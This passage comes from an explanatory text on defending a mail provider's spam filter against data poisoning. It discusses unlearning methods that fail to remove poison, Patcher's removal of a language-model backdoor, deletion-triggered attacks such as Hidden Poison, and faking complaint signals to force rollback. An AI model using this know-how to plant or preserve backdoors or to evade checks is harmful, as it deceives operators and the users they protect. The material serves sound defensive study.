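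An operator could also wrongly believe that unlearning had worked. The usual check uses the model's answers to infer whether an example was in its training data. Most of the eight methods did well on this check, but a more sensitive test based on hidden noise found traces of the poison after every method.

Later work has only partly solved the problem. *MUBox* (2025) also found that unlearning methods give inconsistent results when used to remove known poison. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) proposes steering corrupted data into extra neurons and then discarding those neurons, because older methods fail outside the cases they were built for. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports one exception, a method that weakens selected weights and removed a simple image backdoor when the operator had identified only 10% of the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues included that method among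 the eight they tested, but it did not remove the attacks they used.

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) has the more modest aim of breaking one backdoor without erasing all trace of the data. Given a single reported failure, the software measures how strongly each word of the prompt affected the harmful answer and takes the most influential words as the cue. It then inserts them into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse, while limiting changes to its ordinary behaviour. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The method needs no access to the poisoned data, so it could help a company that bought its model from someone else. In a retraining loop, however, the poisoned data would still be in the store, and the next candidate could learn the same backdoor from it.

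### Deletion requests and evidence

To trace poisoned data, the provider needs the full text of old messages, because a hash can be used to verify a message but not to recover it. Keeping that text may conflict with privacy law. Bourtoule and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to take reasonable steps to erase a person's data on request. An attacker could use such a request to destroy evidence.

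Rollback can also undo a deletion. A user who closed an account on 10 June may have had messages in the training data on 31 May, and a model can memorise them. The provider should retrain that filter without the data users have since deleted before restoring it for more than a short time. A fixed retention period, with access only for investigators, reduces the conflict between deleting data and keeping it for investigations, but it also limits how far back an investigation can go. How long that period should be, and whether the provider may keep data it suspects is poisoned after a deletion request, are partly legal questions.

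Deleting data can complete an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who adds poison along with examples that cancel its effect, then later asks the operator to remove those examples. A spammer, for example, could use some accounts to mark messages with an odd phrase as legitimate and others to mark similar messages as spam. The filter learns nothing from the phrase until the second group of accounts has its data deleted. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports a version for images that stayed dormant until the removal and then became strongly active under several unlearning methods. Exact retraining does not prevent the attack, because the filter still learns from the poison that remains. The provider should therefore run the full acceptance test on every model it produces after a deletion.

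### The cost of an old filter and the case for automatic rollback

The 31 May filter was not trained on June's spam. Suppose it would let through 2,000 more spam messages a day than the current filter, which wrongly blocks 60 invoices a day from a single firm. The provider should then keep the current filter for a day or two, add a rule that delivers the firm's authenticated mail, and train a clean replacement. If the current filter instead passed any message containing a secret phrase, and staff did not know the phrase, they could not write a rule to block such messages, and rollback would be the safer choice.

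Automatic rollback is wise when a new model fails suddenly and badly, for example by blocking half of all legitimate mail within an hour of release. Any recent version is then better than the current one, even if it is slightly poisoned, and waiting for a person to respond does more harm than a day of outdated filtering. Automatic rollback is useless against a slow attack like the one in June, because it would restore the previous night's filter, which would also be poisoned.

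The signal that starts the rollback must also be hard to fake. Suppose the provider normally gets 200 complaints a day and rolls back automatically at 300. An attacker with 100 accounts could file just one complaint from each and bring back a filter they already know how to evade. They could keep that filter in service indefinitely by repeating this after every release.

The NCSC advises system designers to plan for a spike in errors and to decide how they would detect one without relying on the model. The mail provider could measure errors on a small hourly sample that staff label, and use complaints only to prompt human review. It could also allow one automatic rollback a week, pause retraining after it, and require human approval for any further rollback that week.
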